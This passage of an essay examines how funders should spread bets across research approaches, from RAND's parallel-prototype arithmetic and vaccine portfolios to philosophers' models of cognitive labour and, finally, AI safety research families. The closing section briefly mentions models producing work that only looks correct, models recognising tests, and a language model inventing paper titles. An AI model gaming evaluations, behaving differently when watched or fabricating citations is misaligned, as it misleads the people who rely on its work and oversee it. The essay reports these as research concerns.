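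DARPA judges each company partly against its own plan, which gives a slow starter credit for being on schedule. This tempts companies to promise only easy steps, so the testers also have to assess whether those steps would lead to a useful machine. That takes expert judgement, which brings back some of the uncertainty that a common score was meant to remove.

DARPA also reopened Stage A in March 2026 and asked particularly for approaches it had not yet evaluated (*Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026). This lowers the risk that DARPA will leave out the best method, as the lithographers did. But the target date is the same for everyone, so a company that enters with a new idea in 2027 will have six years to turn it into a machine worth more than it costs.

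## How many approaches should be funded at once?

DARPA is backing several quantum computing companies at once, although one useful machine would meet its target. The US Air Force faced a similar choice in the 1950s between paying for one design of a new aircraft and paying for several. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, tried to work out when the extra designs were worth the money.

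### Bad estimates and cheap tests

Funding only the design with the lowest estimated cost means relying on early estimates, which can be far too low. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) compared early and late estimates of production costs for 22 military aircraft and missiles. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the number ordered. The late estimates averaged 2.4 times the early ones by one analyst's calculations and 3.2 times by the other's. The ten systems with usable dates entered service an average of two years late.

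Early cost estimates were wrong by widely different factors, so the cheapest design on paper might not be the cheapest in practice. Even by the lower calculation, the changes between early and late estimates ranged from a fall of about 40 per cent to a sevenfold rise. The late estimates averaged 1.4 times the early ones for systems that needed only a small technical advance, and 3.4 times for those that needed a large one.

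In *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, Klein (1962) looked at six fighter aircraft. Four ended up with different engines from those originally planned, five needed extensive airframe changes, and three ended up with quite different missions.

Klein thought that paying for several designs makes sense when a small part of the money buys a large part of the information. Klein compared the developer's task to solving a crime, where the aim is to eliminate suspects quickly and cheaply. With jet engines, for example, a preliminary model costing $5 million to $15 million allowed much better predictions than a paper study, though serious problems could still turn up after engineers had spent $150 million. Bad estimates alone did not justify several designs, in Klein's view. If the only way to find out what a $100 million system will cost is to spend the $100 million, the Air Force may as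 well choose the design with the best early estimate.

Scherer, who was studying weapons programmes at Harvard, disagreed in a comment printed with Klein's paper. He thought that engineers usually learn early whether a design can work at all, but much later whether it will be reliable, cheap to run and useful. He also guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical problems caused less than 30 per cent of the delays and extra costs. He blamed much of the rest on people overselling their programmes or changing the plans. Klein replied that the right decision usually looks clear in retrospect, which is little help to the person making it.

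### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson, another RAND economist, turned the argument into a calculation. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he argued that the case for parallel work is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody is sure which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. In 1961 he published a simple example, which Scherer later critiqued.

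The Air Force wants one new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which test flights show whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a probability of 0.4, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

$$10 + 0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 100 = 90$$

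and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost is

$$20 + 0.64 \times 50 + 0.36 \times 100 = 88$$

and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it makes the Air Force less likely to be stuck with a poor design.

A third prototype costs more than the $7.2 million it saves in development, so it is worth building only if the roughly 4.3 months it also saves are worth the difference. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best number. Four would be best only if a month of delay cost more than about $2.2 million.

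These savings depend on stopping work on the losers. If the Air Force built two prototypes and then developed both into finished aircraft, it would expect to pay $180 million.

Scherer objected that Nelson had ignored the option of trying designs one at a time. The Air Force could build one prototype and, if it was poor, drop it and try another. If the second was also poor, the Air Force would develop the third design whatever the tests showed. This serial strategy costs less than any of Nelson's parallel ones but takes longer.

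| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two at once, then three more if both are poor | 84.7 | 49.5 | 134.2 |

The plan in the last row combines the two strategies. It is cheaper and faster than stopping at two prototypes, and if each month of delay costs $1 million, its total cost is also lower than that of the three prototypes Nelson preferred. Trying one prototype at a time is the cheapest plan in the table only if a month's delay costs less than about $270,000.

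Scherer's own models lead to the same conclusion. In one of them, each approach has only a 1 per cent chance of working. If a company has to try all its approaches at once, the most profitable number is 108, which gives it a 66 per cent chance of success. If it can try them in two batches, the most profitable plan allows for up to 174, which raises the chance of success to 83 per cent and the average time from 1 year to 1.4 years. Profits rise substantially with the second batch, but hardly at all with a third or fourth.

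Scherer also thought Nelson's fixed charge for each month of delay was too simple. People who wait lose the benefit the finished product would have given them in the meantime. The larger that benefit, the more approaches they should run at once.

### How the chances add up

Every design in Nelson's example works eventually. Many research approaches never do, and a funder wants to know the chance that at least one will. If there are $n$ independent approaches and each has a probability $p$ of working, that chance is

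$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With five approaches and a 20 per cent chance for each, it is 0.67.

The formula also gives a rough answer to the question of how many to fund. The last approach on the list matters only if it works and all the others fail, which has a probability of

$$p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

A funder should keep adding approaches until the probability that the next one will succeed where all the others fail, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of trying it. If each approach has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the funder should back four when a success is worth 10 times the cost of trying one approach, and fourteen when it is worth 100 times that cost.

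When each approach is less likely to succeed, it can make sense to fund more of them or none at all. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the funder should try 32 when a success is worth 100 times the cost of trying one approach. If a success is worth only 10 times that cost, the funder should try none, because even the first would cost more than its expected return.

This arithmetic assumes that one success is enough, but often it isn't, because successful inventions differ greatly in value. In the samples Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of total profits. A company whose first success is ordinary may have good reason to keep funding other approaches.

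### When approaches share an assumption

The formula can be badly wrong if the approaches are not independent. Suppose that five approaches all depend on the same assumption, which has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each approach works 40 per cent of the time. If it is false, none of them can work. Each approach still has a 20 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one works is now

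$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^5) \approx 0.46$$

| Number of approaches | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 49.7% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

Funding more approaches cannot raise the chance of success above 50 per cent, because the assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being false. The funder should also fund two approaches instead of four if a success is worth 10 times the cost of trying one approach, and six instead of fourteen if it is worth 100 times the cost.

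Suppose a funder already supports five approaches, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. All five depend on one assumption, which has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and they are otherwise independent. A sixth approach of the same kind would raise the chance that at least one works by only 1.6 percentage points. An approach that doesn't need the assumption, and is independent of the others, would add about as much with only a 3 per cent chance of working. The funder should therefore look for an independent approach, which can be a better addition even if nearly every reviewer expects it to fail. However, reviewers can't reliably tell a 3 per cent chance from a 0.3 per cent chance, and they may not notice an assumption that everyone in the field shares.

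Testing the assumption itself may be better. If each of the five approaches costs $10 million, a $5 million experiment that could reliably show whether the assumption is true would save the funder $50 million half the time.

Correlated failure also strengthens the case for trying approaches one at a time. After five failures, the chance that their shared assumption is true falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. A funder trying the approaches in order could stop early as the chance fell, but would already have spent the money if all five had started at once.

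Approaches can also be linked in the opposite way. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that a problem in basic research sometimes has only one right approach. If exactly one of five equally likely approaches will work, funding all five makes success certain. Five approaches with a 20 per cent chance each can therefore give an overall chance of success of 46, 67 or 100 per cent, depending on how they are related.

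#### A vaccine portfolio

A group of economists who advised governments on COVID-19 vaccines built shared assumptions into their model. In the August 2020 version, described by Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, a vaccine had to pass four hurdles:

- A COVID-19 vaccine had to be feasible at all (probability 0.9).
- Its general technology had to work (0.8 for established technologies, 0.6 for RNA and 0.4 for DNA).
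- Its particular version of that technology had to work (0.8).
- The individual vaccine had to work, and its makers had to be able to produce it in quantity (0.5 for those in the last phase of trials, falling to 0.14 for those not yet in human trials).

In the last phase of trials, a viral-vector vaccine, one of the established types, therefore had a 29 per cent chance of success, and an RNA vaccine had a 22 per cent chance. Ahuja and colleagues concluded that governments should buy a large and varied set of vaccines.

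Suppose a government had ordered two viral-vector vaccines of the same version, both in the last phase of trials. The chance that at least one would work was 43 per cent. Adding a third of the same kind would have raised this to 50 per cent. Adding an RNA vaccine instead would have raised it to 54 per cent, even though the RNA vaccine was less likely to work on its own.

In December 2020, American regulators authorised their first two COVID-19 vaccines, Pfizer's and Moderna's, both RNA vaccines. One outcome isn't enough to judge whether the probabilities were right, but a government that followed the model would have ordered RNA vaccines without having to predict that they would come first.

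### Does competition produce enough variety?

Rival teams have some reason to try different approaches, but Dasgupta and Maskin argue that it is too weak, so someone may need to plan the mix.

Imagine two teams competing for a prize, which they will share if both succeed. Both use a popular approach that has a 50 per cent chance of working for both teams and otherwise works for neither, so each team can expect a quarter of the prize on average. One team considers switching to an unusual approach that has a 30 per cent chance of working, whether or not the popular one does.

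| | Both use the popular approach | One switches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody solves the problem | 50% | 65% |
| Switching team's expected share of the prize | 25% | 22.5% |
| Other team's expected share of the prize | 25% | 42.5% |

The switch would benefit everyone who wants the problem solved, but the team that made it would lose out, while its rival would gain by winning alone more often. A funder could get the team to switch with a grant worth slightly more than 2.5 per cent of the prize.

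Dasgupta and Maskin proved a more general version for two similar teams. In their model, unusual projects are more expensive or less likely to succeed, and similar projects tend to succeed or fail together. When most of the reward goes to the winner, the teams choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin thought the result also applied to universities, where scientists compete to be first, and wrote that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

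The paper calls this theoretical conclusion tentative, and it does not measure how similar real projects are. It also cautions that although scientists often make the same discovery independently, this doesn't show that there is too much duplication, because sensible parallel research normally produces some.

The same paper finds that competition can push teams into taking too much risk. This is consistent with the result about similarity, because several teams can all take large risks on the same idea.

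### Parallel trials or trial and error?

All these calculations assume that the funder can list the approaches and knows roughly what could go wrong. In 1997 an American mining company and a German engineering firm began building a plant to process iron ore in hot, pressurised hydrogen, a method nobody had used on that scale. De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006) report in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* that the engineers had drawn up detailed lists of risks, but the listed problems hardly ever occurred. For more than a year, the engineers fixed one unexpected problem only to find another further along the process. Each repair took days of cooling the plant and clearing out the explosive gas. The plant finally ran successfully in March 2001.

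Building a second plant on a different principle would have been very expensive, and the plant would probably have had its own unexpected problems. For one company, learning by trial and error made more sense. The industry as a whole did pursue several approaches, but the competitors developing other technologies failed to make them work.

*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) compared the two strategies in a computer simulation. The simulation treated a project as a search across a landscape, where each location is a set of design choices and its height is how well that set works. A team moves uphill in small steps until it can't climb any further. If the choices interact strongly, the landscape has many low peaks and a team can easily get stuck on one. Starting several teams in different places and keeping the best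 result then helps, so a more complex problem normally justifies more parallel trials.

Sommer and Loch found that this advice can reverse when some important factors are unknown. The teams then compare designs using an incomplete test, so the one that scores best may not work best in use. In a simple project, decisions about the known factors are still sound, but in a complex one an unknown factor can make those decisions wrong too. So each trial reveals less as complexity grows, and the best number of trials may fall. The teams do better by learning as they go, unless they can test their designs in realistic conditions.

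*Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* (Sommer, Loch and Dong, 2009) later tested these ideas on 58 new companies in Shanghai. It found that trial and error had the most potential for companies facing a lot of unforeseeable uncertainty. Parallel trials were better if the business was also complex, but only if the company could wait to see how each version performed in the market before choosing one. The sample is small, and launching a product is different from developing a scientific approach, but the condition about waiting seems important for research. The lithographers who voted in 1998, for example, were choosing between methods that nobody had yet run in a working chip factory.

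De Meyer and colleagues suggest that a team with serious gaps in its knowledge should first learn enough to understand the problem, and only then start parallel trials.

### When to concentrate on one approach

| | Favours several approaches | Favours one approach at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests | Cheap compared with full development | Almost as expensive as the finished product |
| Delay | Very costly | Not very costly |
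| Reasons for failure | Different for each approach | The same for all of them |
| Quality of the tests | Close to real use | Likely to miss important factors |
| Skilled people | Small teams can make progress | Progress needs most of the available experts |

Prototypes can be too expensive to build more than one. If each of Nelson's prototypes cost $20 million instead of $10 million, the second would not be worth building even if each month of delay cost $1 million, because it would save only $19.2 million in money and time. In practice, a prototype of Boeing's 777 airliner was so expensive that the company planned to get the design right the first time, and an airline later bought the first 777 that flew.

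The supply of good engineers can limit the number of approaches more than money does. In his comment on Klein's paper, Scherer warned that pursuing several approaches can spread the best engineers too thinly. Dasgupta and Maskin argue for variety but make a similar exception, noting that a single project may be best if a larger project produces more per person or dollar.

Suppose a field has twenty specialists, who would have a 60 per cent chance of success as one team. If a team of ten would have a 40 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of two independent teams succeeds would be 64 per cent, so splitting up would be slightly better. If a team of ten would have only a 30 per cent chance, the combined chance would be 51 per cent, and the specialists should stay together. A funder would need to know how success depends on team size, and a new approach usually has no record that shows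 this.

Scherer had also seen programmes stall because engineers produced alternatives faster than managers could evaluate them. Rivalry can also change who works on a project. A company may assign its best people because it has a competitor, or move them elsewhere if it thinks it will lose.

A field can keep a second approach going without splitting in half. A small team may be enough, as the implosion group at Los Alamos was.

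## Do scientific communities keep enough rival approaches alive?

Robert Oppenheimer could assign a small group to work on implosion, but most scientists choose their own projects. If they all read the evidence the same way, they may all join the most promising approach and leave nobody working on its rivals. Philosophers have used mathematical models and computer simulations to study when this happens and what might prevent it.

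### When everyone makes the sensible choice

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs of it or build models by guesswork. They all used X-rays because they agreed that any one chemist was more likely to succeed that way, but only model-building could have solved the problem.

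In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds when $n$ chemists use it is

$$p\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $p$ is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. The first few chemists make the most difference. Kitcher also assumed that at most one of the methods can work, so the two chances can simply be added.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, $p$ is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and $k$ is 0.2. A chemist working alone has an 11 per cent chance of succeeding with X-rays and a 5 per cent chance with model-building.

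| How the chemists choose | Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the method more likely to work | 20 | 0 | 59% |
| A planner maximises the overall chance | 12 | 8 | 79% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 15 | 5 | 76% |

The last eight chemists to join the X-ray group raise its chance of success by only about 4 percentage points. If they built models instead, they would add 24.

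The bottom row shows what happens if the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.9 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to building models would have a 5.4 per cent chance, so somebody switches. Others follow until five are building models, when everyone has about a 3.8 per cent chance and nobody gains by switching. The chemists end up with nearly the best division of labour without a planner, though too many still use X-rays. This fits Dasgupta and Maskin's conclusion that people competing for a prize choose projects that are too similar.

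Ambition is less likely to spread researchers across rival methods if a method is almost useless until enough people use it. Suppose, in Kitcher's second version of the model, that each method needs eight of the 20 chemists to reach full strength. A chemist who switched alone from X-rays to model-building would have a 1.3 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 3 per cent for staying, so nobody switches. But if a laboratory of five switched together, each member would have a 4.1 per cent chance, and the community's chance of success would rise from 60 to about 81 per cent. Kitcher concluded that science may benefit from laboratory directors who can take their staff with them when they change methods.

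These results depend on the assumptions that chemists know how promising each method is and how many colleagues are using it. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised both. Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* says that slightly weaker assumptions change how the models behave, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The more general point, that one more researcher adds little to a crowded approach, depends on much weaker assumptions.

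Kitcher also considered whether scientists could solve the problem by accepting the best-supported theory while pursuing another. He thought this makes sense only for someone who cares about what the whole community discovers, because a person who simply wants true beliefs has no reason to develop a theory that is probably false. This seems too strong, since an unlikely theory can be worth one scientist's time if its success would be valuable enough. But Kitcher gives a good example in the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists' calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents. His work benefited geology, whether or not he was being reasonable.

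### Who gets the credit, and who gets the students

Scientists usually give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that this rule helps spread effort sensibly across research programmes. A scientist in a small programme shares the credit with fewer people, so a weaker programme can still attract some scientists. Crediting the first team also makes sense because society gains little when a second team finds the same thing.

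Strevens thought that rewarding only the first discoverer favours the stronger programme more than rewarding every success would. For example, suppose two programmes have independent 60 and 40 per cent chances of success, however many scientists join them. If every successful programme earned a reward and its members shared it, scientists would divide 60 to 40. If only the first to succeed earned a reward, and each were equally likely to be first when both succeeded, the programmes' expected rewards would be 0.48 and 0.28, and scientists would divide about 63 to 37.

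An approach also needs new recruits to survive from one generation to the next. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) simulated 100 laboratories, about half of them cautious and half willing to take risks. Cautious projects succeeded 80 per cent of the time and earned one unit of credit, while risky projects succeeded much less often but earned between 2 and 20. Students from the most successful laboratories then founded their own.

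Fierce competition for jobs helped the risk-takers, because a few of them were so successful that they trained much of the next generation. But when students could not repeat their supervisors' success, cautious laboratories tended to take over. A field could therefore lose its bold approaches even if no individual scientist became more cautious.

### Can scientists share too much?

In the models so far, scientists already know how promising each approach is. Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied what happens when they have to find out by trying. Imagine doctors with two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works 50 per cent of the time. Treatment B works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. The simulation runs as follows:

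1. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that B is the better treatment.
2. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment they currently think is better.
3. Doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
4. They update their confidence using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and start another round.

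A doctor who gives up on B stops learning about it, because results from A provide no information about B. Suppose a doctor who is 52 per cent confident in B tries it and sees 480 successes. About one batch in ten is at least that unlucky. Bayes's rule lowers the doctor's confidence to 48 per cent, so the doctor goes back to A. If all the doctors see every result, one unlucky batch can make several of them switch at once. If they all switch, they produce no more evidence about B and never discover their mistake.

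Zollman compared groups in which every doctor saw everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, in which each doctor saw only two colleagues' results. The ring groups took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better treatment. Unlucky results reached fewer doctors at a time, so someone was more likely to keep testing B.

Stubbornness can also keep rival approaches alive. In a later version of the model, Zollman gave the scientists much stronger initial opinions, and the groups that shared everything became the most reliable. When scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman called the ideal "transient diversity": rival approaches last long enough to be tested properly, and then the group converges.

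#### A narrow range of problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulation under a wider range of conditions. It found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is very hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and almost no difference between the options, and that otherwise it only slows everyone down.

A batch of 1,000 patients has about a 46 per cent chance of making B look worse than A if B's true success rate is 50.1 per cent, a 25 per cent chance if it is 51 per cent, and only a 3 per cent chance if it is 53 per cent. According to a 2016 draft of the same paper, six doctors in a ring beat six who shared everything by only about 2 percentage points when B's success rate was 51 per cent, and there was effectively no difference from 53 per cent upwards.

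The draft called cutting communication "a robustly poor recommendation", while the published paper more mildly treats the models as stories about what could happen. Either way, the advice against cutting communication seems right, because scientists rarely know in advance how hard their problem is, and larger experiments also protect them from bad luck without withholding results from anyone.

#### The stomach ulcer story

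Zollman's real example was the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had blamed bacteria since the nineteenth century, and others blamed acid. In 1954 a leading American specialist, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his stain was poor at revealing the kind of bacteria involved. Researchers concentrated on acid for about thirty years. Then Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and Marshall drank it to show that it caused illness. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman suggested that the field might have found the answer sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it.

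However, the bacterial theory had few supporters left for Palmer to discourage. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed English-language medical papers from the decade before 1954 and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned it. Researchers probably did so because earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria, others could not repeat their results, and patients improved when doctors reduced their stomach acid or cut the nerve controlling it. Many doctors also thought that ulcers had several causes, including stress, so they were not choosing between two theories as Zollman's doctors choose between two treatments.

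The original story is still popular. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, use it to show that diverse groups are less likely to agree too early. Ulcer researchers did neglect a correct approach for decades, so the case is a useful warning, but it is weak evidence against sharing results. In the history that Radomski and colleagues describe, the acid theory attracted researchers partly because its treatments seemed to work, which suggests a different danger.

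### Copying what seems to work

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) used 2,301 simulations to test whether scientists should follow the theory that seems most successful. In each, between 20 and 200 simulated scientists carried out 2,500 experiments on an artificial world with some regular patterns hidden in random noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network used to predict the results. Scientists with poor theories tended to copy parts of other scientists' theories, and Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the copiers preferred the theories that seemed best.

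The scientists could judge a theory only by the data they had collected, but Louis and Dubova could also compare it with the whole artificial world. Theories looked better than they were even when no scientist copied another. The gap was larger in more complicated worlds and in communities that strongly favoured apparent success.

Copying success made the worst theories more accurate and the best ones less accurate. Among the worst quarter of theories, the typical error was 114 in communities that strongly copied success and 168 in those that did not. Among the best quarter, it was 88 in the copying communities and 68 in the others. The copying communities in this comparison were the ones best at recognising good theories, so poor judgement does not fully explain why their best theories were less accurate. Their scientists had stopped exploring, and their theories made much more similar predictions.

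This trade-off may be acceptable to a hospital, which mainly wants to avoid bad treatments. It works poorly for scientists looking for a new explanation, because they need only one excellent theory and can tolerate many bad ones.

Louis and Dubova then used a computer to search for the habits that made theories look most successful. The search found strong copying and very flexible theories, which can fit random noise as well as real patterns. Compared with randomly chosen habits, this combination ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

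Unlike real scientists, the simulated ones each held one theory at a time, and everyone in a community copied success equally strongly, so there were no stubborn individuals like du Toit. Louis and Dubova point out that influence in their best-looking communities was about as unequal as citations are in real fields. This is weak evidence that real scientists copy success to the same degree, because citations can be unequal for many other reasons, such as a paper's age. They suggest that funders choose between families of theories instead of backing a single theory, so that some variety remains within the winning family.

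### When everyone asks the same AI

Scientists who all ask the same AI system for advice could also end up copying the current leader. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated communities of 100 research teams. Each team made 20 yes-or-no decisions about its research. An AI system could advise on 10 of these, such as how to analyse data, but not on the others, such as how to work with patients. The best choice for one decision often depended on the choices made for others.

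In the simplest version, the AI advised every team to copy the computational choices of whichever team was doing best. This reduced the variety of research strategies by 25 per cent on average. The advice still improved the final results when the ten decisions it covered were largely independent of the other ten and the teams did not ask for it too often. When the two sets of decisions were closely linked, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use made the results worse. A method that worked well for the leading team did not necessarily suit a team whose other choices were different.

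The AI helped the more capable teams least. Teams that could explore 15 of the 20 decisions by themselves improved faster at first with AI but often finished behind similar teams without it, so the harm would not have shown in early results.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Random advice.** The AI picked one of the top 10 per cent of teams at random and recommended its choices. This helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely separate.
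- **Personal advice.** The AI told each team which single change would help it most. This worked on a much wider range of problems and, when teams used it lightly, preserved or slightly increased the variety of strategies.

Personal advice did well partly because the simulated AI could usually predict exactly what each change would achieve. The advice did only slightly worse in a test where the AI sometimes made mistakes, but real AI systems predict experimental results much less accurately. The simulation may also understate the harm from bad advice, because its teams recognised bad advice immediately and lost only the time they spent asking for it.

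Singer and Garzino Demo propose building teams of AI agents that approach problems differently. This could keep more approaches alive if the agents really are different. Ten copies of one language model with different instructions might still overlook the same possibilities.

### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can disprove a general rule with one counterexample. Zollman's model shows that sharing more results does not always make a community more reliable, but it cannot show how often real communities share too much. To find out whether the model applies to their own field, scientists would need to know roughly how much better the best approach is than its rivals, which is what they are trying to discover.

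In his own review of this research, Zollman (2025) writes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe, and different problems call for different networks.

The value of transient diversity is more convincing because it appears in models that work in different ways. Rosenstock and colleagues accept it in their 2016 draft, though they reject the advice to communicate less. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result from a simulation with no network. Some of the simulated scientists made small changes to the accepted theory, some added to it, some ignored it and tried theories at random, and some repeated the previous experiment. The scientists who ignored the accepted theory helped the community find the truth sooner. Mixed communities did best overall when judged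 on speed, how long they kept the true theory, and how often experiments could be repeated.

The simulations by Zollman, Devezer and Fazelpour may share a mistake, because they fix the quality of each option from the start, while real approaches improve as people work on them. The simulations therefore leave out the possibility that an approach may look weak mainly because it has been neglected.

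### Technologies that win by being early

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied this possibility for technologies in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next user, and so on. After 100 people have chosen A, it is worth 20, but B would be worth 34 if they had all chosen it instead. They are locked in to the technology with less potential, even though each of them chose the one that was worth more at the time.

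Arthur also showed that chance can decide the winner when people have different tastes. If enough early users happen to prefer one technology, it can gain such a lead that even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it.

One of his real examples was nuclear power. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, and the experience engineers gained helped this design dominate civilian power stations. Some engineers thought gas-cooled reactors would have been better with as much development. Nobody can be sure, as with the electron projection method that chipmakers dropped. A more famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, is also disputed. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that there was little reliable evidence that its main rival was faster.

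Research approaches can gain from being popular in much the same way, because a widely used approach has more tools, more students trained in it and more reviewers who understand it. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure*, a paper on how scientists reach agreement, argues that the consensus in a research network can depend on the path its members took to reach it. But lock-in can end, as it did when neural networks and the bacterial theory of ulcers came back after decades out of favour.

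### When a leading scientist dies

Historical cases cannot easily show what would have happened if the dominant approach had been weaker. In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin got closer to an answer by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They compared these scientists' specialised fields with similar fields whose leaders were still alive. The timing of these deaths had little to do with how promising the research was, so later differences between the fields were probably due to the deaths.

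After a leader in a field died, their collaborators published less in it, while scientists who had never worked with the leader published about 8 per cent more. These scientists drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most came from outside the field rather than being established rivals within it.

When they died, few of the leaders had the power to block others' grants or papers, which suggests that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge them. Newcomers were less likely to enter fields where the leader's collaborators were close-knit or controlled funding and journals.

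This is better evidence than any of the simulations that real fields sometimes have too few approaches. It does not show that the leaders were wrong, or that their fields would have done better without them from the beginning. Citations measure attention, and the study covered only the life sciences. It also could not count ideas that outsiders never pursued because a leader lived to old age. A funder looking for the approaches a field is missing may learn more from people who considered joining it but did not than from its current members.

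## How have bets on AI safety approaches turned out so far?

AI safety researchers are trying to build systems that stay safe even when they become more capable than the people checking them. Developers now train a language model on a lot of text, then adjust it to give more of the answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. This works as long as the ratings are right. If a model writes a program that reviewers don't fully understand, they may reward it for code that only looks correct. Further training then makes the model better at producing work that looks correct.

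Safety approaches are hard to compare because a model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Safety researchers have no measurement that reliably distinguishes these cases, whereas protein scientists could check a predicted shape against a laboratory result.

### The main approaches and what they assume

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts work from the year ending 30 November 2025 into about 70 research agendas. Many belong to five broad families, each of which depends on an assumption that could be false.

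| Family | What researchers do | Main assumption | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from feedback | Reward good behaviour, correct bad behaviour and repeat | Good behaviour that people can check will carry over to situations they can't | Over 500 |
| Helping people judge difficult work | Have AI systems criticise each other, or argue opposite sides before a human judge | True claims are easier to defend than false ones | 2–20 on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones |
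| Studying a model's internals | Look for the parts of a network that represent particular concepts or steps | Those parts exist in a form people can understand | 100–200 on reverse engineering, 50–100 on sparse autoencoders and similar tools |
| Designs with built-in guarantees | Have an AI produce plans or programs with proof that they meet a safety specification | People can write down what "safe" means and model the world accurately enough | 10–100 |
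| Mathematical theory of agents | Work out how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions | Real AI systems will resemble the theory closely enough | 1–10 on most agendas |

The estimates are rough because Arb's team spent about two hours on each entry and one person can count towards several agendas. A reader from AE Studio, a company in the review, also complained that its entry listed three papers whose titles a language model had apparently invented. Arb has since replaced them. But such errors could hardly explain the gap between the largest and smallest families. The eight theory agendas with staff estimates total 14 to 73 people, while training from feedback has more than 500.

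The families are only partly rivals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the development of a trustworthy system into defining its purpose, building it and checking that it works as specified. For example, training from feedback is mostly a way to build a system, while studying a system's internals is mostly a way to check it. The families still compete for researchers and money.

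Training from feedback has already won in terms of adoption, since nearly every developer uses it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that models have followed their developers' rules better as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. However, adoption is weak evidence about safety, because companies would need this training to make a useful product even if they did not care about safety.

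### MIRI's mathematical programme

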